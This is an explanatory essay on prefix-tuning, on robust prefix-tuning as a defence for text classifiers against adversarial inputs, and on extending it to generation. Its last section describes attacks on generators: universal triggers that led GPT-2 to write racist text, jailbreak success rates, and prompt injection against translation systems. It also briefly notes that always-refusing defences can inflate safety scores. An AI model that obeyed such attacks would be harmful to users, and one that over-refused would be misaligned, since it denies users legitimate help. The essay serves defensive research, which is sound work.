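# Extending robust prefix defences from text classification to open-ended text generation

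## What is a defensive prefix?

A defensive prefix is a short sequence of vectors or tokens that a developer places before a language model's input to make the model harder to mislead. The developer trains only the prefix and keeps the model's own weights *frozen*, meaning unchanged. An attacker might try to get spam past a filter, or get a chatbot to write something it was trained to refuse. Retraining a large model against each new attack is expensive, whereas a prefix is small and easy to add or remove.

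In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) built a defence of this kind for models that sort texts into categories and left its extension to text generation for future work. How hard that extension is depends on how a language model produces text.

### Tokens, activations and attention

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each vocabulary entry coming next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this step for every token in the reply. Each token therefore becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it. Models that generate text this way are called *autoregressive*. Nearly all current chat models are autoregressive, and according to *Cassandra* (2026),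 a paper on running reasoning models on small devices, the autoregressive transformer remains the dominant architecture despite work on alternatives.

A transformer is a stack of layers (24 of them in GPT-2 medium, the model that Yang and Liu used). Each token enters the stack as a vector, and each layer computes a new vector for each position in the sequence. The vector at one layer for one position is an *activation*, so a thirty-token input to GPT-2 medium produces 720 of them. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, write $h_i^{(j)}$ for the activation of layer $j$ at position $i$, and $h_i$ for the activations of all layers at that position, joined end to end. The model then obeys

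$$h_i = \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}),$$

where $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\phi$ stands for the weights, and $h_{<i}$ is everything the model has computed for the positions to the left. To get the next token's probabilities, the model multiplies the top-layer activation at the last position by a fixed matrix and rescales the result so that it sums to one. That last position is the *output position*. The rest of the text affects the next token only through its effect on the activations there.

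Two operations take place inside a layer. A small feed-forward network works on each position separately, as *TokenGate* (2026) sets out in its account of the standard design, and *attention* moves information between positions. From each position's activation, attention computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions up to $i$, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

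$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the key vectors. The important detail is that the sum stops at $i$. Later positions draw on earlier ones, never the reverse. Whatever stands at the very front of the sequence can therefore influence every activation after it, while nothing a user types later can alter the activations at the front. For the same reason the keys and values at earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, and serving software stores them for reuse in what engineers call a key-value cache.

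### Prefix-tuning

Li and Liang began from the observation that context can steer a language model without changing its weights. For example, putting "Barack" first makes "Obama" far more probable as the next word. They reasoned that some context might steer a model through a whole task, such as describing a table of data in a sentence. In their preliminary trials, GPT-2 and BART failed to follow plain written instructions, and only the much larger GPT-3 succeeded. Searching for better wording is computationally difficult because words are discrete, so a search can't move gradually from one word to another.

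So they gave up on words. Prefix-tuning adds a few positions at the front that hold no tokens at all, and treats the activations at those positions, at every layer, as numbers to learn. The rule is

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position,} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$P_\theta$ is a matrix with one row per prefix position, and each row is long enough to hold that position's activations at all layers. At a prefix position the model simply copies the row. Everywhere else the frozen model computes as before, except that its left context now contains the prefix. Training consists of showing the model pairs of inputs and wanted outputs and adjusting $\theta$, and only $\theta$, so as to raise the probability of the wanted outputs. (Adjusting the matrix directly proved unstable. Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix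 together with a network that expands it, then threw the network away and kept the expanded result.)

The prefix acts on the rest of the text through attention. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, rewrite the attention output with a prefix as

$$o_i' = (1 - \alpha_i)\, o_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v'_j,$$

where $v'_j$ is the value vector at prefix position $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to it, and $\alpha_i$ is the total of those shares. In other words, the prefix shrinks the ordinary output somewhat and adds a pull in directions that training has chosen. How much a pull of this kind can change, especially over a long answer, is a harder matter.

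Prefixes take little storage. For one table-description task, Li and Liang's prefix had about 250,000 parameters, while the GPT-2 model it steered had 345 million. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights, so it would need a full copy of the model for every task, whereas an operator using prefixes keeps one model and a small file per task. The model can also process requests from different users in a single batch, each with a different prefix, because they all use the same weights. This small size and modularity appeal to a defender, who can add, replace or withdraw a prefix without changing a model that other people depend on.

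Li and Liang designed their prefix for text generation. On restaurant descriptions it scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, against 68.2 for full fine-tuning. On news summaries it did slightly worse than fine-tuning (36.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a similar measure), even with a larger prefix amounting to 2% of the model's parameters. The outputs were short, averaging about 23 tokens for the descriptions and 23 words for the summaries, and the input largely determined their content. These results are good evidence that a prefix can steer this kind of generation, but they don't show that one can control several paragraphs of free conversation.

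Prefix-tuning has since become less popular. Wang and colleagues report that few people now use it and that, on modern large models, it performs worse than LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights. They are recommending their own replacement, but *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) also describes prefix-tuning as the less popular technique. It nevertheless uses a simplified form of prefix-tuning to store long documents as a trained key-value cache, and finds that this works better than LoRA for that purpose. How well prefixes work seems to depend a good deal on the task.

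### Soft, hard and misnamed prefixes

The vectors in $P_\theta$ need not correspond to any word, so the prefix is called *soft*. A *hard* prefix consists of ordinary vocabulary tokens that one could type, even if an algorithm chose them and the resulting text reads oddly. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between hard and soft prompts.

An intermediate option is to train vectors at the input layer only and let the frozen model compute the layers above, as Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) do in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Five such vectors for a model of 11 billion parameters contain 20,480 numbers. Li and Liang rank hard prefixes as the least expressive option, input-layer vectors as more expressive, and vectors at every layer as the most expressive. Input-layer vectors rank above hard prefixes by definition,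 because the embeddings of real words are among the vectors that training could find. Li and Liang support the ranking of every-layer vectors above input-layer vectors with an experiment on GPT-2, in which input-layer vectors reached at most 62.2 BLEU on the restaurant task, compared with 69.7 for the full prefix. But Lester and colleagues found that on language-understanding tasks, input-layer vectors matched full fine-tuning once the model reached 11 billion parameters, so the advantage of tuning every layer may shrink with scale.

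A soft prefix is more powerful than a hard prefix but less legible. Replacing each learned vector with the nearest real token produces gibberish and, according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), loses all of the improvement that the vectors brought. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, did better by training a separate model to describe soft prompts in plain language. When used as prompts, these descriptions kept on average 32% of the original's performance. An auditor can at least read a hard prefix, and an operator can use one with any model that accepts text. A soft prefix is tailored to the model it was trained on, and using it requires access to that model's internals.

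Some defences insert a vector deeper in the model. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reserves an empty position after the user's last token, hides it from attention in the lower layers, and fills it at a chosen middle layer with a vector computed by a small network. This is not strictly a prefix, since it comes after the request. Because tokens cannot attend to later positions, the vector can shape the answer but cannot change the model's activations for the request. Li and Liang had tried a similar placement, with learned activations between the input and output, and got slightly worse results than with a true prefix (67.9 BLEU at best, against 69.7). They attributed the difference to this restriction.

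"Prefix" has yet another meaning in *Prefix Guidance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where it refers to the opening of the model's own answer. A chat model's input normally consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The answer comes next. *Prefix Guidance* supplies the first words of that answer, for one model "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and lets the model continue for fifty tokens. A separate classifier then judges whether the continuation objects to something harmful. If it does, the refusal stands. If the continuation gives only a made-up excuse, the system discards it and answers the request afresh. This defence has little in common with prefix-tuning, since it trains no vectors and places nothing before the input.

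### Classification as one-token generation

Yang and Liu applied a method made for generation to classification. This is possible because an autoregressive model can classify by generating the name of the class, an approach Lester and colleagues had already used. Yang and Liu arrange each example as a context, a question and an answer marker. For film reviews, the context is the review, such as "one from the heart", the question is a sentence describing the task, which is the same for every review, and the answer marker is a special token that separates the question from the label. The model processes all of this from left to right, and the next token it produces is the label, "positive" or "negative".

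The output position $o$ is therefore the position of the answer marker, and training the prefix means maximising

$$\log \left[ W\!\left(h_o^{(L)}\right) \right]_y,$$

the log-probability of the correct label $y$, where $h_o^{(L)}$ is the top-layer output at $o$ and $W$ converts it into probabilities over the vocabulary. The token at $o$ is the same marker every time. If two reviews get different labels, the difference must have come from earlier positions by way of attention, and it must show up in the activations at $o$.

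The model can still output any token in its vocabulary, so the prefix must be trained to restrict it to the two labels. Lester and colleagues found that, with an unsuitable style of pretraining, several of their mid-sized models never learned to produce a legal label on many tasks and scored zero, often because they copied part of the input or returned nothing. When the training works, the system's whole behaviour is the choice of one token at one position, with a known right answer.

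### Adversarial inputs

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, although a human reader would still give it the original label. In one of Yang and Liu's examples, the attack changes "one from the heart" to "One from te hart". A reader can still tell that the reviewer liked the film, but the prefix-tuned model changes its answer from positive to negative.

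Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, give the idea a precise form. An adversary is a function $A$ that takes a sentence $s$ and returns a set of altered versions, each close to $s$ by some measure of distance. The robustness of a classifier $C$ is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_s \left[ \min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}[C(s') = y] \right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the classifier still returns the correct label $y$ and 0 if it does not. The minimum makes this a worst-case measure, since a single successful alteration is enough to lose the sentence. Pruthi and colleagues allowed changes only to letters inside a word, which people read past easily. One well-chosen change per review cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 90.3% to 45.8%. They had fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way, so prefixes did not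 create this weakness, though they evidently do not cure it either.

Robust prefix-tuning meets such inputs with a second prefix, tuned on the test inputs themselves, which moves the activations at the output position back towards those of correctly classified examples. That presupposes a single output position and a label that counts as correct. For an answer of $n$ tokens the probability of the whole is a product,

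$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

and a classifier is the special case $n = 1$. A chat model's reply may have hundreds of factors, each with its own output position and each dependent on the tokens already written, and there is seldom one correct reply to compare it with. What happens to such a defence when the answer is a paragraph?

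## How does robust prefix-tuning protect a text classifier?

A one-token classifier depends on a single output position, so any successful attack must alter the activations there. Yang and Liu's defence checks and repairs these activations, using the model's behaviour on examples it classifies correctly as the standard.

Robust prefix-tuning works this way because most earlier defences for text classifiers do not suit a frozen model. Some change the model's architecture or word embeddings, and others add a separate detector that the operator has to store and maintain. Either way, the operator loses the small size and modularity that made a prefix attractive. Prefix-tuned models do seem to need protection, even against random noise, which is a milder test than a deliberate attack. Balakrishnan (2022) found that, on most of the corrupted text datasets tested, prefix-tuning lost significant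 performance as the noise increased, while full fine-tuning held up better.

### Describing correct activations

The method starts from a prefix $P_\theta$ that ordinary prefix-tuning has already produced. Yang and Liu run the training set through the frozen model with this prefix and keep the examples that the model classifies correctly, a set they write as $S_C$. For each example $c$ in the set they record the activation at the output position $o$. The activations of layer $j$ become the rows of a matrix,

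$$H_C^{(j)} = \big[\,h_{o,c}^{(j)}\,\big]_{c \in S_C} \in \mathbb{R}^{|S_C| \times d},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in an activation. In practice there are far more correct examples than coordinates, so the matrix gives a fairly full picture of how the layer behaves when the final answer is right.

The next step is principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Yang and Liu subtract the average row, which centres the cloud on the origin, and factorise what remains:

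$$\tilde H_C^{(j)} = H_C^{(j)} - \frac{1}{|S_C|}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top H_C^{(j)} = U^{(j)} \Sigma^{(j)} V^{(j)\top}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the subtracted term is simply the average row repeated once per example. The columns of $V^{(j)}$ are directions in the space of activations, in order of how much the examples vary along them. Taking the first $p$ of these directions as the rows of a matrix $V_p^{(j)}$, Yang and Liu compute

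$$Q^{(j)} = V_p^{(j)\top} V_p^{(j)}.$$

Multiplying an activation by $Q^{(j)}$ keeps the part of it that lies along the chosen directions and removes the rest. Together the directions span a linear subspace, which Yang and Liu call the *canonical manifold* of the layer. ("Manifold" usually suggests a curved surface. This one is flat.)

The choice of $p$ determines how strict the standard for normal activations is. If $p$ equalled $d$, $Q^{(j)}$ would be the identity matrix and every activation would count as normal. If $p were very small, even the activations of unaltered inputs would count as abnormal. Because $S_C$ contains correctly classified examples of every class, a single manifold describes the layer's activations on correctly classified reviews, both positive and negative.

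### Tuning a second prefix on the test inputs

When a batch of test inputs arrives, some of them possibly altered by an attacker, Yang and Liu leave $P_\theta$ alone and add a second prefix $P'_\psi$ of the same shape to it:

$$h_i = P_\theta[i,:] + P'_\psi[i,:] \quad \text{at each prefix position } i.$$

The sequence gets no longer, because the second prefix occupies the same positions as the first. It starts at zero, according to Yang and Liu's post on the THUMT Blog, so the model's first pass over the batch is exactly what the undefended classifier would have computed. From that pass they take the activations at the output position, stack them into a matrix $H_T^{(j)}$ with one row per test input, and measure how much of each lies outside the canonical manifold. The second prefix then has to make this quantity small:

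$$\min_\psi \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \left\| H_T^{(j)} \big(I - Q^{(j)}\big) \right\|_2 .$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, so $I - Q^{(j)}$ removes the part in the manifold and keeps the rest. $N$ is the number of layers involved, counting from the bottom, and is 3 in the main experiments. If the batch has more than one input, Yang and Liu first subtract the batch's average row, as they did with the training activations.

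Gradient descent tunes the second prefix, $P'_\psi$. The program computes how the loss would change with each number in $P'_\psi$, adjusts those numbers slightly, and runs the batch again. After tuning, the model predicts the batch's labels using the summed prefix. Each new batch gets its own second prefix. An operator can tune on test inputs because the loss does not use the true labels.

A case with three coordinates shows what the loss measures. Suppose the training activations of some layer vary widely along the first two axes and hardly at all along the third. With $p = 2$, principal component analysis keeps the first two axes, so

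$$V_p = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = V_p^\top V_p = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1, 0),$$

and the canonical manifold is the horizontal plane through the origin. An altered review produces the activation $h = (2, 1, 3)$. Its projection is $hQ = (2, 1, 0)$, and the part outside the manifold is $h(I - Q) = (0, 0, 3)$, which has length 3. The activation floats three units above the plane.

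The gradient of the distance with respect to $h$ is $(0, 0, 1)$, so the distance falls fastest when the third coordinate is lowered. The operator cannot overwrite that coordinate directly, because the second prefix reaches the output position only through attention, and a change that lowers the third coordinate will usually change the other two slightly. After some steps the activation might be $(1.8, 1.1, 0.6)$, at a distance of 0.6. If the layers above treat a positive first coordinate as a sign of praise, their input is now similar to inputs they handled correctly in training.

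In the same picture, the method cannot correct an attack that moves an activation within the plane. If an attack moves an activation from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(-2, 1, 0)$, the label flips, but the point's distance from the plane is still zero, so the tuning has nothing to correct. The defence therefore depends on the assumption that attacks push activations off the manifold and that the part remaining on it still points to the right label. Yang and Liu took the first half of this assumption from earlier work on adversarial examples, and only the experiments could show whether it holds for text.

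### Accuracy under five attacks

Yang and Liu tested GPT-2 medium with a prefix of ten positions on three datasets. SST-2 consists of film reviews to label positive or negative, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. AG's News has four topics (25% by guessing). In SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (33.3% by guessing).

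Four of the five attacks alter the sentence itself. PWWS replaces words with near-synonyms, VIPER swaps characters for others that look similar, SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence, and TextBugger mixes small changes to characters and words. The fifth attack uses a *universal trigger*, a short token sequence that causes errors on many different inputs when an attacker puts it in front of them. In one of Yang and Liu's examples, adding "lifts mates who" before the review "it's just filler" changes the prediction from negative to positive.

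The table gives accuracy in per cent for a prefix trained in the ordinary way, first without the second prefix and then with it.

| Test inputs | SST-2 (chance 50) | AG's News (chance 25) | SNLI (chance 33.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.48 → 92.59 | 86.42 → 86.50 | 72.48 → 72.74 |
| Word substitution (PWWS) | 16.64 → 50.36 | 43.00 → 53.91 | 25.51 → 34.68 |
| Look-alike characters (VIPER) | 1.92 → 44.65 | 24.55 → 24.93 | 29.69 → 33.64 |
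| Paraphrase (SCPN) | 31.58 → 58.54 | 43.20 → 48.38 | 42.46 → 43.37 |
| Mixed small edits (TextBugger) | 8.84 → 46.68 | 43.22 → 51.79 | 32.88 → 36.59 |
| Universal trigger (UAT) | 5.05 → 85.72 | 52.20 → 76.47 | 30.20 → 71.03 |

Robust prefix-tuning works very well against universal triggers. Without the defence, the attacked classifier mislabels nineteen in twenty SST-2 reviews. With it, accuracy comes within seven points of the score on unaltered text, and within two points on SNLI. Yang and Liu say that, to their knowledge, no earlier framework had defended a large pretrained language model against this attack. Accuracy on unaltered inputs also rises very slightly on all three datasets.

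The results against in-sentence attacks are weaker. On SST-2, the defended classifier scores 50.36% under word substitution, about what guessing would give, and lower still under look-alike characters and mixed small edits. The gains look large because the undefended scores were so low. On SNLI, three of the four in-sentence results are within about three points of chance. The fourth, for paraphrases, is above chance but was almost as high before the defence. The AG's News results look better, with three at roughly twice the chance level, though the undefended classifier already scored 43% on each of them. Under look-alike characters, the defended classifier scores 24.93%, no better than guessing.

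An undefended classifier can score far below chance because the attacker picks alterations that flip its answer. Random guessing doesn't depend on the text, so it scores 50% under any attack. Raising a classifier's accuracy from 2% or 9% to around 50% therefore means that the attacker no longer dictates the answer. But a label that is right half the time on attacked reviews is of little use to someone who has to act on it, even if the same classifier remains 92.59% accurate on ordinary reviews.

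Perfect accuracy may be impossible under some of these attacks because they can change what the text means. Yang and Liu's conference slides illustrate synonym replacement by changing "It's just filler" to "It's hardly filler". The altered review is no longer obviously negative, and a model that switches to "positive" has arguably read it well. It is unclear how many test inputs have this problem, but some of the errors under word substitution may not be failures of the defence.

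### Adversarial training of the prefix

Developers usually harden a classifier with *adversarial training*, which trains the model on altered examples. Yang and Liu tried this as a baseline. During prefix-tuning, they added small worst-case changes to the word embeddings of each training sentence and trained the prefix to give the right label anyway. They also tried variants with an extra regularisation term, but these had poor accuracy, which they took as a sign that the prefix's few parameters are hard to optimise this way.

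The basic version helped against attacks, though somewhat less than the second prefix did. It also improved accuracy on unaltered text, from 86.42% to 89.46% on AG's News and from 72.48% to 77.22% on SNLI. Yang and Liu write that an ordinary prefix with their method is more robust than an adversarially trained one without it, and this is true in eight of the ten comparisons on AG's News and SNLI. The exceptions are look-alike characters on AG's News (24.93% with their method against 26.30% with adversarial training) and paraphrases on SNLI (43.37% against 46.83%). Their method has a wide lead on universal triggers, with 71.03% against 35.76% on SNLI. This comparison omits SST-2 because the figures for its adversarially trained prefix differ between the paper's main results and its appendix.

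The main objection to adversarial training is that it is slow. In the time that standard prefix-tuning needed for 100 passes over the training data, the adversarial version completed only 20. Stopping it there gave slightly better robustness than the full 100 passes, but accuracy on unaltered text fell below that of the standard prefix. The second prefix moves the extra computation from training to use. Yang and Liu call its running time negligible beside that of adversarial training, but adversarial training happens once, while the second prefix requires extra computation for every batch.

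The second prefix can be added to any first prefix, including one trained adversarially. With that combination, accuracy under universal triggers reached 87.26% on AG's News and 76.15% on SNLI. Accuracy under in-sentence attacks on SNLI hardly improved. It ended between 33.88% and 46.92%, and the highest figure, for paraphrases, had been 46.83% without the second prefix.

Yang and Liu also tried adding sentences attacked by word substitution to the SST-2 training set. This is effective if the developer knows which attack to expect. After 100 passes, the classifier scored 56.62% under word substitution, compared with 50.36% for the second prefix alone. Training also helped against the other in-sentence attacks at first. After 20 passes, accuracy was 42.12% under look-alike characters, compared with 1.92% for the standard prefix, and 48.11% under paraphrases, compared with 31.58%. Much of this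 gain was gone after 100 passes, when the two figures were 23.01% and 38.55%. Accuracy under universal triggers never rose above about 10%. Adding the second prefix to the 100-pass classifier raised accuracy to 62.55% under word substitution and 86.38% under universal triggers, while lowering it by less than one point on unaltered text.

For that last experiment, they fitted the canonical manifold to correctly classified examples, both altered and unaltered. They suspect that the two kinds produce different activations at the output position even though the model classifies both correctly, and they left open which examples to use. This is a gap in the method, because the manifold depends on which correctly classified examples are chosen.

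### Layers, batches and mixed traffic

Robust prefix-tuning corrects only three of the model's 24 layers. On the SST-2 development set, Yang and Liu varied the number of corrected layers, $N$, from 0 to 24 in steps of three, counting from either the bottom or the top of the stack. Correcting the bottom layers worked better. They argue that errors accumulate as each layer passes its output to the next, so a small displacement is best corrected early, before it grows. For the in-sentence attacks, correcting any number of bottom layers up to 15 worked about equally well.

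Against universal triggers, however, three layers did significantly better than any larger number. A trigger at the front shifts every later token to the right by the same number of places, and research on transformers suggests that the lower layers carry more information about position. Yang and Liu conjecture that a manifold fitted to those layers therefore captures the shift particularly well. The layer experiment alone cannot confirm this, but it does suggest that the most impressive results in the table depend on something specific to this attack, namely that it displaces every input in the same way.

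The defence's accuracy also depends on the size of the test batch. In the main experiments, Yang and Liu made batches as large as the graphics card's memory allowed, and every input in a batch had undergone the same attack. A deployed classifier often has to handle one request at a time. With a batch size of 1 on SST-2, accuracy under in-sentence attacks barely changed (51.46% under word substitution, for example), but accuracy under universal triggers fell from 85.72% to 73.09%. Two inputs per batch raised it to 84.73%, and four raised it to 86.66%.

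The normalisation step probably contributes to this. With a single input, subtracting the batch average would leave only zeros, so Yang and Liu skip the subtraction. Yet they fitted the manifold to *centred* training activations. An activation that still includes the average can lie off the manifold even if nobody has tampered with the input, and the tuning then pulls it towards the wrong place. Yang and Liu fix this with a fixed normalisation, which subtracts a quantity that doesn't depend on the batch.

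In larger batches, subtracting the average activation cancels any displacement the inputs share. For example, the earlier activations $(2, 1, 3)$ and $(-1, 0, 5)$ have an average of $(0.5, 0.5, 4)$, so their third coordinates become $-1$ and $1$. The loss then measures a distance of only 1 for each, although both points were far above the plane. Measurements against universal triggers show the opposite of what this cancellation would suggest. The same tokens precede every input in these attacks, so one would expect the defence to suffer most there. The tuning evidently does more than undo a common shift, and the geometric picture, though useful, does not fully explain why the method works.

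Yang and Liu used development data under attack to choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each tuning step. This gives the defence an advantage it would lack in real use, where an operator does not know in advance which kind of attack to expect. They addressed this with a harder test on SST-2, in which the test set combined two kinds of input and the classifier had to handle inputs one at a time, with a single learning rate chosen under universal triggers. With an adversarially trained first prefix, the defence raised accuracy from 18.12% to 70.04% when universal triggers were combined with mixed small edits. When look-alike characters were combined with mixed small edits, accuracy rose from 17.76% to 46.02%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

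The combination closest to everyday traffic is unaltered reviews together with attacked ones. When the attacks were mixed small edits, robust prefix-tuning raised accuracy on this combination from 60.65% to 69.71%. If the two halves were equal in size and the classifier kept an accuracy above 90% on the unaltered half, it classified fewer than half of the attacked reviews correctly. The defence therefore still helps when the operator cannot tell which inputs are hostile, but it remains weak against in-sentence attacks.

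### What the second prefix does to attention

To see how the model's behaviour changes under in-sentence attacks, Yang and Liu examined the attention weights in the top layer, leaving out the prefix's share and rescaling the rest. In the altered review "One from te hart", the undefended model gives the misspelt fragment "te" a lot of weight. With the second prefix, attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens. The top layer then behaves much like a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up the contributions of all the words so that no single word dominates.

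For universal triggers, the researchers used attention weights to measure each token's importance. In "lifts mates who it's just filler", the trigger scores highest in the undefended model. The second prefix shifts the importance back to "filler", the word a human reader would also rely on. According to the THUMT Blog, a quantitative analysis found both patterns statistically significant.

These observations are suggestive, but Yang and Liu warn against reading too much into them. Attention weights are an unreliable guide to which words caused a prediction. Each vector that the top layer averages already contains information from the words before it, so averaging does not really discard word order. The in-sentence example is also a case where the defence worked. The defended model still mislabelled more than half of the SST-2 reviews that TextBugger had altered, so if attention was evenly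 spread there too, it did not prevent those errors.

### The optimal-control reading

The idea of correcting activations with a projection came from work on neural networks in general. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, treat a network as a system that moves through time, with one layer per time step. The activation $x_t$ is the state of the system, the weights $\theta_t$ are fixed, and a control signal $u_t$ can nudge the state on its way:

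$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \theta_t, u_t).$$

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that looks for the sequence of adjustments with the lowest total cost. This total consists of a terminal cost for ending in the wrong place and a running cost for straying along the way.

Ordinary training is *open-loop* control in this scheme. The developer settles the parameters once, by minimising the terminal cost on labelled examples, and they stay the same for every later input. That works well while later inputs resemble the training data, which an attacker will try to prevent. *Closed-loop* control measures the state during operation and chooses the nudge accordingly, much as a thermostat responds to the actual temperature of a room. At test time nobody knows the right label, so Chen and colleagues set the terminal cost to zero and keep only the running cost,

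$$\mathcal{L}_t = \| \mathcal{E}_t(x_t) - x_t \|_2^2 + u_t^\top R\, u_t ,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_t$ maps a state to its counterpart on the manifold of ordinary data. In the linear case this map is the projection that principal component analysis provides. The last term penalises large nudges.

Yang and Liu fit their method into this framework. The first prefix is a control fixed during training, and the second closes the loop by responding to the activations that the test inputs produce. Their loss is the distance to the manifold without the penalty on large corrections, although starting from zero presumably keeps the corrections modest. Their control is also coarser than that of Chen and colleagues, who compute a separate signal at each layer for each input. Yang and Liu use one short prefix for a whole batch, and it can affect the output position only through attention.

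The theory gives some reason to expect the defence to work, under rather special conditions. Chen and colleagues prove an error bound for networks with linear activation functions and linear manifolds. They also trained a tiny network on 1,500 artificial data points, where their controls raised accuracy on attacked data from 86% to 100%. *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022) gives a more extreme example, a linear classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% on attacked data. The attack in that example pushes the points off a one-dimensional subspace, so moving them back towards it restores accuracy to 100%.

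The in-sentence results cluster around chance, which would not happen if attacks on text always moved the activations off the manifold and a prefix could always bring them back. Either some of the damage occurs within the manifold, where the loss cannot detect it, or ten prefix positions are too weak to reverse it. Yang and Liu's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for applying the method elsewhere, because a better manifold would fix only the first problem. On the THUMT Blog, Yang and Liu named building a better canonical manifold and extending the method to text generation as future work.

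## What do attackers want from a text generator, and how is their success measured?

Every attack in Yang and Liu's experiments aimed to make the classifier return a wrong label. A film review has only one possible wrong label, and an AG's News article has three. Attackers of a text generator have more goals to choose from because it can write almost anything. They may want forbidden content, obedience to a planted instruction, abusive text, a mistranslation that nobody notices, or a very long answer. The goal matters to a defender because refusing to answer stops some of these attacks but achieves the attacker's goal in others.

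### Triggers that steer a generator

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses one method to find universal triggers for classifiers, question-answering models and GPT-2. Against a classifier, the target is a single label. The question-answering models select their answer from a paragraph, so the researchers planted a phrase in that paragraph and counted a success only if the model returned exactly that phrase. Against their main model, the triggers succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions and 48.3% of "who" questions.

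Neither kind of target works for GPT-2. A fluent model continues whatever the user has written, and no single continuation fits every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed at a type of content. They collected a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of racist texts and looked for the trigger $t_{adv}$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{Y},\; t \sim \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid t_{adv}, t, y_{<i})\big),$$

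where $t$ is the user's own text, drawn from a collection $\mathcal{T}$. The sum falls as the tokens of the racist texts become more probable. A classifier's loss has one term for the label, whereas this one has a term for every token of the target. Thirty short statements written by hand were enough to stand in for $\mathcal{Y}$.

The resulting trigger was a nonsensical sequence of six tokens. Wallace and colleagues read 100 samples that the smallest GPT-2 produced after it and found an explicitly racist statement in 63. The trigger's one meaningful word, used alone, produced such statements in only 2 of 100 samples. The full trigger also worked 58% of the time on the 345-million-parameter version, the size that Yang and Liu later defended as a classifier, although nobody had optimised it for that model. However, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023)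 reports that only 6 of the 24 possible orderings of the trigger's four words produced coherent racist output.

To stop such an attack, a defence has to steer the model back to any one of many harmless continuations. Refusing is also safe, but it may deny help to a user whose own request was innocent and whose prompt contains a trigger from a third party.

### Jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it would normally refuse. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a request, using 520 harmful requests on each of two older open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By human judgement, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3.

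These low figures come from one attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it would help the attacker. Most jailbreaks scored poorly, but an attacker who used the most effective one for each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model.

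The correct response to a jailbreak is refusal, so the defence doesn't need to recover any other answer, but it is difficult to refuse only when necessary. A system that refuses every request stops every jailbreak, so any claim of safety has to be accompanied by the *benign pass rate*, the share of harmless requests that the system answers. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a label for surveys in computer security), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of the 28 earlier studies they compared evaluated jailbreaks solely by attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain what the attacker wants. They warn that a trivial defence that always returns safe-looking but uninformative text can do well on this measure.

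### Planted instructions and wrong translations

In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model processes for a user, hoping the model will follow it instead of the user's own instruction. Translation is a clear test because the system should translate any instruction it finds in the text and never carry it out. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024), the strongest attack on English-to-Japanese translation averaged 0.83 against Claude 3, 0.69 against GPT-4 and 0.42 against Llama 3 70B, where higher scores mean more successful attacks. The measure probably counts some incompetence as success for the attacker, since a system called CycleL, which could barely translate unaltered text, got 0.44. The models are also two years old.

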